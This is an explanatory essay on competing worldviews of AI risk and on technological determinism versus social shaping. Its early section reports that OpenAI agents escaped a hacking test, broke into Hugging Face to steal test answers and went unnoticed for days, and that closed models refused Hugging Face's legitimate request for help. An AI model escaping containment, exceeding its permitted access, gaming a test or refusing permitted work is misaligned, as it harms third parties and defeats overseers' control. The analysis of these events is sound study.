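# The Worldviews Behind Competing Accounts of AI Risk

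## The rival views of AI risk and what a worldview is

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will seriously harm people, or even cause human extinction. Researchers, company founders and critics disagree about how likely that is and what form it would take. Some expect AI to kill everyone. Others expect it to make everyone rich, to gradually displace people from running their own societies, or to change the world about as fast as electricity did. They follow the same news, and many have read one another's work, so a lack of facts is probably not the main reason they disagree. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists new to the subject, describes a clash of worldviews that also affects where billions of dollars go and which policies get written.

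AI is advancing quickly. Williams reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete in half of their attempts has doubled every three to four months since 2024. He also reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The wider economy had changed much less as of May 2026, when growth was average and unemployment was under 5 percent, according to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026).

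### One incident, several readings

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools) escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test answers. They began to escape on July 9 and attacked on July 11, according to the Reuters reporting in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, and OpenAI did not notice for several days.

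The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the AI safety community largely saw a crisis for alignment, the problem of making increasingly capable AI systems behave as their makers intend. The blogger Scott Alexander, who collected the arguments in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, thought the incident was predictable and was puzzled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed shaken. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, warned his own side against overclaiming. He suspected that OpenAI had never given some of these models any alignment training, in which case their behavior is weak evidence about whether such training works.

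Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, gave a different explanation in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She said that OpenAI had neglected basic engineering practices that would have prevented the break-in, and that talk of autonomous machines lets the company escape responsibility while making its products look powerful.

Supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, saw the attack as support for their cause. Hugging Face had asked the top closed models for help, but the models' safeguards misclassified the request as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to a downloadable Chinese model. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, promoted this as a victory for openness, and the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organizations to share open security tools.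 Alexander points out that the Chinese model only reviewed the transcript after the attack had succeeded, and failed to identify the culprit. According to Alexander, the economist Tyler Cowen was somewhat reassured by how little damage there was. Alexander answered that minor damage could come before something much worse, just as light rain falls at the outer edge of a hurricane.

A few people called the affair a marketing stunt. This is the weakest reading, because law enforcement got involved and Altman said that OpenAI paused training afterwards, which would be an expensive way to get publicity. The other readings mostly accept the same sequence of events, and the details are consistent with more than one of them. In the test, called ExploitGym, the models were instructed to use only the intended method of attack but were not told which method that was, and they failed if they used another.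 Alexander concludes that the agents disobeyed their instructions and also did what their training rewards. Khlaaf's reading and the safety community's are also partly compatible, since a company can be negligent and have models that are hard to control, but they disagree about what needs fixing.

### The positions

The doom view holds that superhuman AI built by anything like present methods would probably take control from humanity and destroy it. Its best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. According to the encyclopedia article *Nate Soares*, their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that building superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" would very likely end in human extinction. The Star's *When AI goes rogue*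 (2026) defines superintelligence as "AI that outthinks humans across the board". MIRI's problem statement, as summarised in Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), reasons that an AI smarter than people would pursue goals that do not match human well-being, and would gather control and resources to reach them. MIRI therefore wants governments to act together to halt or strictly limit development. Its June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), pointed readers to a treaty summary and a Stop the AI Race march.

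Much of the argument depends on how AI would get that far. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, though researchers haven't agreed on a test for it. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. Thompson reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives it a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2028. Williams uses the term "superintelligence perspective" for a set of beliefs common among people who work on AI safety: within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after. Someone could accept all of these beliefs and still expect the result to be wonderful.

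Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, because they think progress is good, or unavoidable, or both. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues for this in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Oldenburg and Papyshev quote his belief that "everything good is downstream of growth", and he holds that more technology can solve any material problem. He sees stagnation as the danger, and thinks regulators and pessimists would cause it. Effective accelerationism, an online movement often shortened to e/acc, shares his enthusiasm. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, put more weight on inevitability, and argued in a 2025 essay that societies have little choice about which technologies they end up with. The claim that progress is inevitable is separate from the claim that it is good, since a development can be inevitable and bad. eNCA's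 *Doomers and boosters* (2026) notes that accelerationists also make their fortunes from AI's success. Accelerationists in turn accuse the doomers of being a front for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals, but neither accusation is much evidence of who is right about AI.

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Jan Kulveit and colleagues proposed it in 2025, and Jedlička (2026) outlines and criticises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*. In this account, AI takes over jobs and then economic decisions, AI-generated content changes how culture develops, and government comes to rely on AI systems that are effective but leave citizens no real part in it. Institutions gradually stop serving people, who cannot reverse the change, even though no machine has seized power. Atoosa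 Kasirzadeh describes a related scenario with a more violent ending, in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights accumulate and weaken society until they set off a chain of events that ends in irreversible collapse.

Narayanan and Kapoor, both of Princeton University, set out the normal-technology view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, as a general-purpose technology that spreads slowly and stays under human control, and they expect its transformative effects to take decades. In a later guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they explain that a long causal chain runs from better AI models to effects on society, and that benefits and harms arrive when people deploy AI, which gives institutions many chances to intervene. They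 consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. Yet their expectations for AI's effect on labor are, by their own account, at the more aggressive end of the range among economists, and they warn that AI could bring the familiar ills of earlier technologies, such as inequality.

A fifth group puts present harms first. According to Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company dismissed her for pointing out the risks of ever-larger language models. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Critics in this group point to biased policing, hiring software that marks down women's résumés, and contractors in Kenya who did traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay. Many of them think that talk of extinction draws regulators' attention away from these harms. In its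 research philosophy, which Oldenburg and Papyshev compare with the MIRI and Andreessen texts, DAIR calls for technology that serves marginalised communities and holds that people may refuse a harmful system even when engineers know how to build it.

The speed at which these views expect things to happen is a poor way to sort them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI's effects to build up over years, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, so both hold gradual-disruption views, but they reach opposite conclusions. They disagree about whether people and institutions will push back as harm accumulates. Narayanan and Kapoor think the slowness makes adaptation possible. Kasirzadeh uses the image of the frog in slowly heating water, in which slowness is part of the danger because nobody jumps out. Jedlička complains that in both disempowerment scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse and none slows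 the process down, which he finds hard to square with history. Rapid progress doesn't separate the views well either, since Yudkowsky fears it and Andreessen hopes for it.

### What a worldview is

A threat model is a causal account of how AI leads to harm, covering what acts, through which steps, how fast, and what could stop it. Technology executives published several in the summer of 2026, which Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists with their proposed remedies. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body to test models before release, Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued for giving defenders open models, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips. The remedy tends to follow from the threat model. Huang's makes sense if the main danger is attackers with better tools than defenders, but much less sense if the danger is a model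 that nobody can safely run.

A worldview is the set of background assumptions about how the world works, and what matters in it, that a person brings to the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor include vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, methods of inquiry, predictions and possibly values among its parts, and they say that these reinforce one another.

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's conclusion, and people on opposite sides may have different cruxes. Recursive self-improvement is a crux for Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years. It is not a crux for Narayanan and Kapoor, because they think the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the software, where a better design cannot remove them.

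People use the word "worldview" for at least three different things. One is a causal picture of the world, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the steps from AI capability to social effect. Events can, at least in principle, be evidence for or against such a picture.

Sometimes a worldview means a set of values. In the texts that Oldenburg and Papyshev compare, MIRI cares above all about survival, Andreessen about growth and abundance, and DAIR about justice for people whom technology companies have ignored. No measurement will settle which of these matters most. A DAIR researcher could agree with everything Narayanan and Kapoor write about how technology spreads and still want to refuse a system that those two would be content to regulate.

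"Worldview" can also mean a standard of proof, meaning how much evidence a claim needs and who has to supply it. Williams holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which makes him sceptical of the superintelligence perspective. But he knows of no conclusive argument against it, so he thinks it should still weigh heavily in collective decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor had a dispute of this sort with the *AI 2027* team, who pressed them to describe the world of 2035 or 2045 and considered it a deficiency that they would not. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that such scenarios are meaningful only to people who already hold the other worldview.

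A position that combines a description, a prediction and a prescription is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor call "AI is normal technology" all three. If the prediction failed, the prescription might survive. They also say that a new breakthrough should not count against them, because their forecast depends on slow adoption rather than on weak models. That seems fair, but it means that the relevant evidence is how fast AI spreads and whether humans stay in control, and benchmark scores are weak evidence of either. They are not entirely consistent about how far their claims depend on one another. They expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong wholesale, yet they also say that a reader can coherently accept their economic arguments and reject their safety arguments.

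On the causal picture alone, the positions compare roughly as follows.

| Position | What drives technology? | Who or what acts? | Is the past a guide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom | A race between AI developers, and later AI's own research | Superhuman AI with goals of its own, unless governments stop it first | Mostly not: nothing smarter than humans has existed before |
| Accelerationist | Markets and the growth of technology itself | Entrepreneurs and engineers, with regulators in the way | Yes: technology has made people richer |
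| Gradual disempowerment | Present trends and incentives | No single agent: the economy, culture and the state drift together | Only partly: earlier institutions needed human labor and consent |
| Normal technology | Invention, then products, then slow adoption | People and organizations, using AI as a tool | Yes: electricity and the internet took decades |
| Present harms | Companies and existing inequalities of power | Companies, and communities that can resist them | Yes: old injustices return in new systems |

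Real people fit these rows only loosely. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two sides, and press labels often reflect a person's mood about AI more than their assumptions. eNCA groups Amodei with the doomers, although his company builds some of the most advanced models in the world. It puts the computer scientist Yann LeCun in the go-faster camp, but the only view it reports from him is that warnings of existential danger are overblown. Narayanan or Gebru could say that as readily as an accelerationist could.

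## The case that technology follows its own course

Technological determinism is the thesis that technology develops by its own logic and largely dictates social change. People who accept it will see less point in asking whether a given AI system should be built, because they expect someone to build it anyway. Most scholars of technology reject the thesis and hold that groups and institutions shape what engineers build. Allan Dafoe wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject and later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In a 2025 interview with the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he recalled that the Cornell department where he began his doctorate treated determinism as a straw man that nobody serious defended.

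Outside universities, the view that technology follows its own course is close to common sense. In *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary complains that nearly every influential American who discusses AI, from Senator Bernie Sanders to the computer scientists who know it best, presents it as a force that is partly out of human control and that people must adapt to.

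### Two claims under one name

The political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, reduces the strong form of determinism to two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all its patterns of life, and that changes in technology are the most important single source of social change. Few people have defended this openly, but the anthropologist Leslie White did. He put technology at the bottom of every culture, with social systems resting on it and philosophy on top. The standard objection is that nobody can prove it, because climate, religion, markets and politics also change societies, and historians cannot isolate one primary cause. In the weak form, as Jedlička describes it, society also influences technology, but technical momentum still carries more weight.

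Winner's hypotheses are about what technology does to society. People also use "determinism" for the claim that inventions arrive in an order nobody chooses. The view that Winner calls naive technological determinism in *Do Artifacts have Politics?* combines the two claims, but one can be true without the other. Hero of Alexandria built a primitive steam engine and a wheeled cart that ran on wooden rails. The engine remained a toy, theaters used the cart to wheel gods onto the stage, and ancient society carried on much as before.

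In other cases people adopt a technology freely but get effects they never chose. Winner gives an example from a study by the anthropologist Pertti Pelto. In the 1960s the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland, took up the snowmobile to make herding faster. Herders could do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept the animals tame. The herds shrank, possibly because the mechanized roundups strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and run the machines, so they sold their animals and left herding. A highly egalitarian community very quickly became hierarchical. Pelto concluded that neither technology alone nor culture alone explained the change, since individual differences also affected how people coped. Winner suggests that "technological drift" may be a better name than determinism for this process, in which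 many innovations interact in ways that no one planned. The claim that nobody controls the process is weaker than the claim that its outcome is fixed.

Dafoe divides determinist ideas further. Technological politics is the idea that people build their aims into things. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Technological momentum is the inertia of systems in which people have already invested a lot of money, such as American cities laid out for cars. Dafoe also includes Winner's worry about unintended consequences. None of these ideas requires inventions to come in a fixed order.

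Dafoe was most interested in long-run patterns that seem to persist whatever anyone decides. Germany and Japan returned to their prewar growth paths within about a decade of 1945, and the number of transistors on a chip rose so steadily that engineers could predict it years ahead. He noticed that scholars who study single decisions tend to find human choice, while those who study centuries tend to find structure. He thinks both can be right at their own scale, but that the determinists needed to explain how millions of free decisions add up to a predictable trend.

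### How competition could force adoption

Dafoe argues that military and economic competition forces people to adopt new technologies. He is answering opponents of determinism, who often say that a new device merely opens a door and compels nobody to go through it. In his theory, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, groups are free to ignore a new technology, but one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger. That group competes with its neighbors for land, trade or capital, and the neighbors either copy the technology or lose resources to those who have it. This can happen without anyone wanting the overall result and without technology having a will of its own.

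The competition need not involve actual fighting, because people anticipate it. Dafoe borrows the term "vicarious selection" from a historian of aviation, who pointed out that engineers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing airplane after airplane. Governments can likewise adopt a weapon before they lose a war for lack of it. This makes the theory harder to test because, as Dafoe admits, a critic can attribute the same government's behavior to an ideology of military greatness.

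Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa rulers gathered everyone who knew how to make firearms in one place and paid them not to make any, and Japan did without guns for roughly 200 years. Then in 1853 Commodore Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and cannon to open the country to trade. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Competition ended the refusal, but only after two centuries, and a delay that long would matter enormously if the technology were dangerous. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that Japan could hold out for so long only because the sea protected it. Dafoe picked the case because it is unusually clean, so it illustrates the mechanism well but is weak evidence of how often it operates.

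The theory holds only when rivals compete hard and can reach one another, the technology gives a real advantage, and enough time passes for that advantage to affect the outcome. Where competition is weak, local politics and ideas have more influence. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he notes that governments still respond strongly to claims that they are falling behind an adversary. In his thesis he put environmental limits above competition, because a society can defeat its rivals and still exhaust the land it lives on.

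What wins out in competition may be bad for the people involved. Dafoe's example is the spread of farming, which probably left the median person in worse health for thousands of years.

A simple model, which is not Dafoe's, shows why the size of the advantage matters. Suppose adopters hold a share p of resources, and their resources grow by a factor of eˢ relative to those of refusers in each period. The odds, p/(1 − p), grow by the same factor, so the logarithm of the odds rises by s per period. Going from a share of 1 percent (odds of 1 to 99) to 99 percent (odds of 99 to 1) raises the log-odds by 2 × ln 99, or about 9.2. This takes about 9.2/s periods, which is 92 if s = 0.1 and 18 if s = 0.5. The spread looks slow at first. With s = 0.1, adopters hold only about 9 percent after 23 periods, a quarter of the way through.

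If governments impose a penalty c on adopters, such as a tax or a trade sanction, the log-odds rise by s − c per period. With s = 0.1 and c = 0.06, the same change takes 230 periods instead of 92. The penalty reverses the spread only if c is larger than s. It also has to reach every rival, because a country that penalizes only its own adopters leaves foreign adopters with their full advantage. The model is crude because it keeps s constant, although a technology may be worth less once everyone has it, and leaves out the possibility that refusers band together against adopters.

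### The Mechanize essay

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) apply determinism to AI with far fewer caveats. All three worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, before founding Mechanize. Fortune reported that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called Besiroglu a traitor for the move.

Their argument starts from the fact that technologies depend on earlier ones, as the telescope depends on ground lenses. These dependencies form what they call a tech tree, which people discover rather than design. They also argue that economic incentives push nations to adopt AI, because any nation that declines will fall far behind. Humanity will therefore develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides now. They expect AI that replaces workers to beat AI that assists them, since a person with a vacuum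 cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

Much of their evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminum. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Determinists have long used such cases. Winner describes how the anthropologist A. L. Kroeber made the same point with Bell and Gray, and how the French social theorist Jacques Ellul argued that once conditions are right, almost any trained person who attacks a problem will solve it. Kroeber's conclusion was narrower than Mechanize's. He thought that a culture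 in a given condition will produce certain inventions, but he denied that the telephone's appearance in America in 1876 had been predetermined from the beginning of time.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable, but weaker evidence that societies are, because Hall and Héroult worked in similar industrial economies and could draw on the same chemistry. Winner asks whether Ellul and Kroeber had assumed what they claimed to discover, since a theorist who looks only at the overall rate of invention will not see the effect of individual decisions. Historians also have no list of inventions that were possible but never made to compare with the list of those that several people made at once.

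Even if an invention is bound to come, its date can matter. After Hiroshima, the physicist Werner Heisenberg consoled his colleagues by saying that if Otto Hahn had not discovered uranium fission, Fermi or Joliot might have done so a few years later. Hahn discovered it in December 1938, and a delay of a few years could well have meant that nobody had an atomic bomb before the Second World War ended.

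Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Dafoe similarly argues that the basic ideas behind neural networks existed long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful, and that cheap computing lets any doctoral student experiment until someone makes the breakthrough. This suggests that there is a limit on how early each advance can come, and that it is very likely to come not long after that.

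People's choices can still affect the timing within this window. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, points out that Google chose to publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that OpenAI began as a nonprofit with donors who expected no return. He thinks such decisions brought general AI decades closer. That is hard to establish, but the argument from computing costs doesn't rule out a difference of at least several years.

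Barnett and colleagues also argue that isolated societies converge. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues also name the wheel as an invention on which separate civilizations converged, but Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys and never used them for transport. He adds that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. These cases are evidence against a fixed order of inventions. They are weaker evidence against Dafoe's theory, which implies that such differences will last as long as societies are out of one another's reach.

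Barnett and colleagues respond to the obvious counterexamples, which are technologies that people have held back. They argue that the United States could nearly stop building nuclear power plants because coal and gas do almost the same job. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. Human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so a generation of restraint is weak evidence against their view. In the model, s is close to zero for nuclear power and cloning, so a modest penalty can stop them, but s is large for nuclear weapons.

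Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues have quietly narrowed their claim from technologies in general to those that offer a decisive advantage. He also calls their position unfalsifiable, because they can say that any technology people gave up must not have been decisive. The claim is narrower, but it is testable if someone can estimate the advantage before finding out whether people went ahead with the technology. Many people are trying to estimate this for AI, though they disagree widely.

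Drago's best counterexample is solar power. Governments and investors funded it before it could compete, and renewable energy now costs about as much as fossil fuels or less. Barnett and colleagues could answer that solar power would have become cheap eventually, and Dafoe too suspects that people exaggerate how much early choices change a technology's path. But the timing still matters a great deal to the climate.

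### Whether fixed inventions mean fixed outcomes

Even if the order of inventions is fixed, the consequences might still be open. *Human agency at stake*, a post by senyakk on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Mechanize that full automation is inevitable but argues that who owns the machines and who benefits from them is not predetermined. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a blogger compares the former British colonies. Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully, while in India the process displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

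The same blogger is more of a determinist than most and thinks that how a society produces things largely shapes how it treats people. For instance, plow farming rewards physical strength more than hoe farming does, and it was associated with more patriarchal societies. This belief makes the blogger worry about AI, because a government that does not depend on its citizens' work has less reason to treat them well. The blogger therefore faults Mechanize mainly for overlooking where automation pushes societies, while the other critic faults it for overlooking how much remains open after automation. Both objections mean that automation could be inevitable without being good.

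Mechanize's essay says little about that step. The blogger counts "a paragraph and a half" of possibilities offered without evidence. Barnett and colleagues list material abundance, longer lives and an end to chronic pain, but they do not explain how these would reach people whose labor nobody needs. Mechanize does argue the point in another post, which Drago quotes. It predicts that people will share widely in the wealth because rich countries already redistribute income on a huge scale.

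He also quotes an earlier estimate by Barnett, who put the chance of wages falling too low to live on at about one in three over the next 20 years and two in three over the next century. The two positions are compatible if people can live on investments and government payments. But people's survival would then depend on whoever controls the wealth continuing to pay them. Barnett does not rule out that humans will eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution. Drago thinks the history of oil states, where governments can get rich without a productive population, is mostly discouraging.

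A person can believe that a technology is coming and still be pessimistic about it. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, wrote in 1947 that he and his colleagues could not suppress their work, because that would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers. He saw only a very slight hope that the good it did would outweigh the harm. Winner quotes him and Heisenberg as scientists who felt caught up in something they could not stop.

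Inevitability also does not show that anyone should hurry. If people can only delay a technology, they need to know whether the delay is worthwhile. Barnett and colleagues weigh the benefits of automation mainly against the wish to keep human labor relevant, and hardly consider that extra time might help societies prepare for dangers. Drago's objection is weaker. He asks why people who believe automation is inevitable are recruiting engineers to bring it about, but those people say openly that they want it sooner, which is consistent with believing it will happen anyway.

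In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit disputes the determinism itself, arguing that Barnett and colleagues ignore the possibility that agency at large scales could change, and that a civilization able to act intentionally could choose its path through the tech tree. Yet Jedlička criticizes Kulveit's own hypothesis of gradual disempowerment as essentially deterministic. Kulveit concedes that humanity is not very coordinated now. His objection shows that the future could be open, but gives little reason to expect enough coordination before advanced AI arrives.

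### How the doom view uses determinism

Defenders of the doom view also treat some outcomes as nearly inevitable, yet they ask governments to halt AI development. They reason that if companies and countries keep racing, someone will probably build superhuman AI, and that if anyone builds it with methods like today's, disaster will probably follow. Neither claim implies that the race must continue.

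Suppose, as a made-up example, that there is a 90 percent chance the race continues, a 90 percent chance that someone then builds superhuman AI, and a 90 percent chance that this leads to disaster. Multiplied together, these give about a 73 percent chance of disaster by this route. If a treaty cut the chance of a continued race to 30 percent and the other two numbers stayed the same, the result would fall to about 24 percent. A person can therefore be very pessimistic about what happens after the race and still consistently work to stop it. Mechanize's founders, by contrast, think nobody can do more than delay it.

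The claim that a superhuman machine would lead to disaster no matter who builds it is more deterministic than anything in Dafoe's theory, since it leaves almost no role for the builder's intentions or institutions. But it concerns one technology and rests on arguments about whether people can control such a machine. Someone can accept it without believing that technology in general determines social change.

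Still, the harder competition drives the race, the harder it is to arrange a halt. In the model, governments would have to impose a penalty larger than the advantage on every serious competitor, including their own companies. Believers in the doom view can answer that superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else, so rivals who understood this would want to stop for their own sake. Japan's rulers had no such answer in 1853, because Western guns and steamships strengthened the countries that had them. The answer works well for the final, fatal system but less well for the systems before it, which bring real profits and military advantages, because nobody knows in advance which of them will be the last safe one.

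Warnings can also make a race worse. Zachary recalls the letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, which warned President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs of a new type might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. The letter helped start the Manhattan Project, which aimed to beat Germany to the bomb, although Germany never made a sustained effort to build one. A government warned that superintelligence is close may likewise decide that it should build it first.

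## The case that societies shape technology

Social shaping, the main rival to determinism, is the thesis that groups, institutions and meanings determine which technologies people build, in what form and for what use. If it is right, nobody can forecast AI's effects on a society from the machines alone, because those effects also depend on how people understand and respond to them.

### How the bicycle got its shape

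The best-known version of the thesis is the social construction of technology, which the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker illustrated with the bicycle. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), they asked who cared about bicycles in the bicycle's early years and what bothered those people. Older histories had traced a nearly straight line through the high-wheeled penny-farthing to the modern bicycle and treated the other designs as failures.

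They call these people relevant social groups. Members of a group attach the same meaning to a device, whether or not they use it. One group was the "anti-cyclists", who threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels. Women were another, since custom confined them to tricycles. In 1885 a magazine told a young lady that riding a bicycle was not sinful in itself, and might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church.

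Different groups can understand the same object differently, which is known as interpretive flexibility. The young men who rode the penny-farthing for sport wanted speed. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, so manufacturers made the wheel larger to let riders go faster without pedaling faster. At 60 turns a minute, a 56-inch wheel covers about 10 miles in an hour and a 40-inch wheel only about 7. Women and elderly men considered the penny-farthing dangerous, because the rider sat almost directly above the front wheel and flew over the handlebars if it hit a large stone. Designers who worked on that problem made the front wheel smaller and moved the saddle back.

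The argument ends in closure, when the groups come to regard the problem as solved. Sometimes a manufacturer declares it solved. One advertisement promised "almost absolute safety" on a bicycle, though engineers knew its rider still sat too far forward. The air tire won acceptance in another way. Dunlop meant it to reduce vibration, but racing cyclists did not mind vibration, the public found the tire ridiculous, and most engineers thought it a monstrosity. Spectators laughed when it first appeared on a racetrack, until it beat every rival. The cyclists and the public then accepted it as a way to go faster, without agreeing that vibration was a problem.

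Pinch and Bijker stress that this outcome was not logically necessary, because people could have cared more about comfort, and a racetrack is a poor test of a bicycle for ordinary roads. That seems right, but once people had settled on speed, no negotiation could have made the old tires faster. The case suggests that groups choose the test and that physics strongly influences which design passes it.

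The theory is also weak on power. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, object that it treats groups as equal participants in design and does not explain why one group's view prevails. Bijker later noted that the Edison Company was in a strong position in electric lighting because it held patents, but he did not ask why patents confer strength or why only some firms can defend them. He finds the relevant groups by asking a few participants who else mattered, then asking those people the same question. Klein and Kleinman point out that this can miss anyone the participants shut out. Their own approach starts from the "rules of play", which give some groups more resources than others.

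This objection matters a lot for AI because, according to Jedlička, a few corporations control the leading research. Society may well be shaping AI even if most of its members have no part in the decisions.

### Railway gauges and lock-in

Path dependence means earlier decisions and accidents limit the choices people have later. Lock-in happens when a choice becomes hard to reverse, often because other people have built around it rather than because it was the best one.

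The standard example is railway gauge, the distance between the rails. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each of five connected railways would earn 10 more a year on a wider track but lose 6 for each of the other four whose trains could no longer run through. A railway that switched alone would gain 10 and lose 24, so none switches, although all five would be better off if they switched together.

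Britain settled its "gauge war" by law in 1846. For the United States, Jedlička gives much of the credit to the Union's victory in the Civil War. *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830–1890* (Puffert 2000) describes a slower process. Early railways chose their gauges partly because their engineers came from different traditions and partly to match nearby lines, which produced nine regions, each with a common gauge, by the 1860s. Growing traffic between regions then gave companies a reason to standardize, and the regional pattern favored 4 feet 8½ inches. The dates fit this account better, since the South's main conversion, in which workers narrowed 13,000 miles of track in about 36 hours, came in 1886, two decades after the war.

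That conversion also shows that people can undo a lock-in if they are organized enough. The southern railroads were running a cartel, so they already had a way of acting together. But Puffert's *Tracks across Continents, Paths through History* describes breaks of gauge within India and Australia as expensive burdens on commerce even today.

A determinist can accept all of this, because historical accidents affected only the distance between the rails, not whether industrial countries would have railways. Path dependence is most persuasive when the alternatives perform about equally well, which is also when competition puts the least pressure on anyone to pick a particular one.

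### Roland's open door

The military competition that Dafoe describes makes weapons a harder case for social shaping. The military historian Alex Roland nevertheless denies that military technology is deterministic, writing instead that technology "opens doors". In *War and Technology* (2009), written for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, he argues that technology shapes warfare (how armed forces fight) but not war itself, which is far older than any modern weapon.

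Jedlička finds two decisions in this image, one to open the door by inventing a device and another to walk through it by using the device. In modern times, those who want to go through can also pay others to open the door, as governments do when they fund military research.

The image explains why an invention does not determine its own use, but it leaves out what can happen to those who decline to use it. If military competition is strong enough, a government may be able to refuse a new weapon only by accepting defeat. An army that adopts the weapon also changes the lives of people who didn't want it and had no say in the decision. *Is military technology deterministic?* (Roland, 2020) goes further than the image and concludes that nothing in human behavior is deterministic. Even if that is true, it doesn't help much with forecasting, because free behavior can still be fairly predictable.

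### Jedlička's critique of the gradual scenarios

In August 2026, Jedlička applied these ideas to scenarios in which AI slowly weakens humanity, mainly Kasirzadeh's accumulating crises and the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe in *Position* (2025). He called them deterministic, referring partly to the philosophical thesis and partly to a habit of building scenarios around technical momentum.

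Jedlička's main criticism is that the scenarios lack negative feedback, which resists a change instead of reinforcing it. He traces this gap to their reliance on systems theory, which describes how economies and states affect one another but is poor at describing people who organize and fight back. He grants that determinism has some uses, such as identifying physical and energy limits that will constrain AI whatever people want.

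He then describes several social mechanisms that could redirect events, beginning with interpretation. People act on what they believe about a situation, and their actions can make the belief true. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, public reaction to AI will depend partly on what people think it is doing. When a company dismisses workers, whether the public blames AI may matter more than whether AI was the real cause. This is plausible, but a bank run only illustrates reinforcing feedback. Beliefs about AI could slow its development if they lead to restrictions, or speed it up if they persuade investors and governments that they are in a race.

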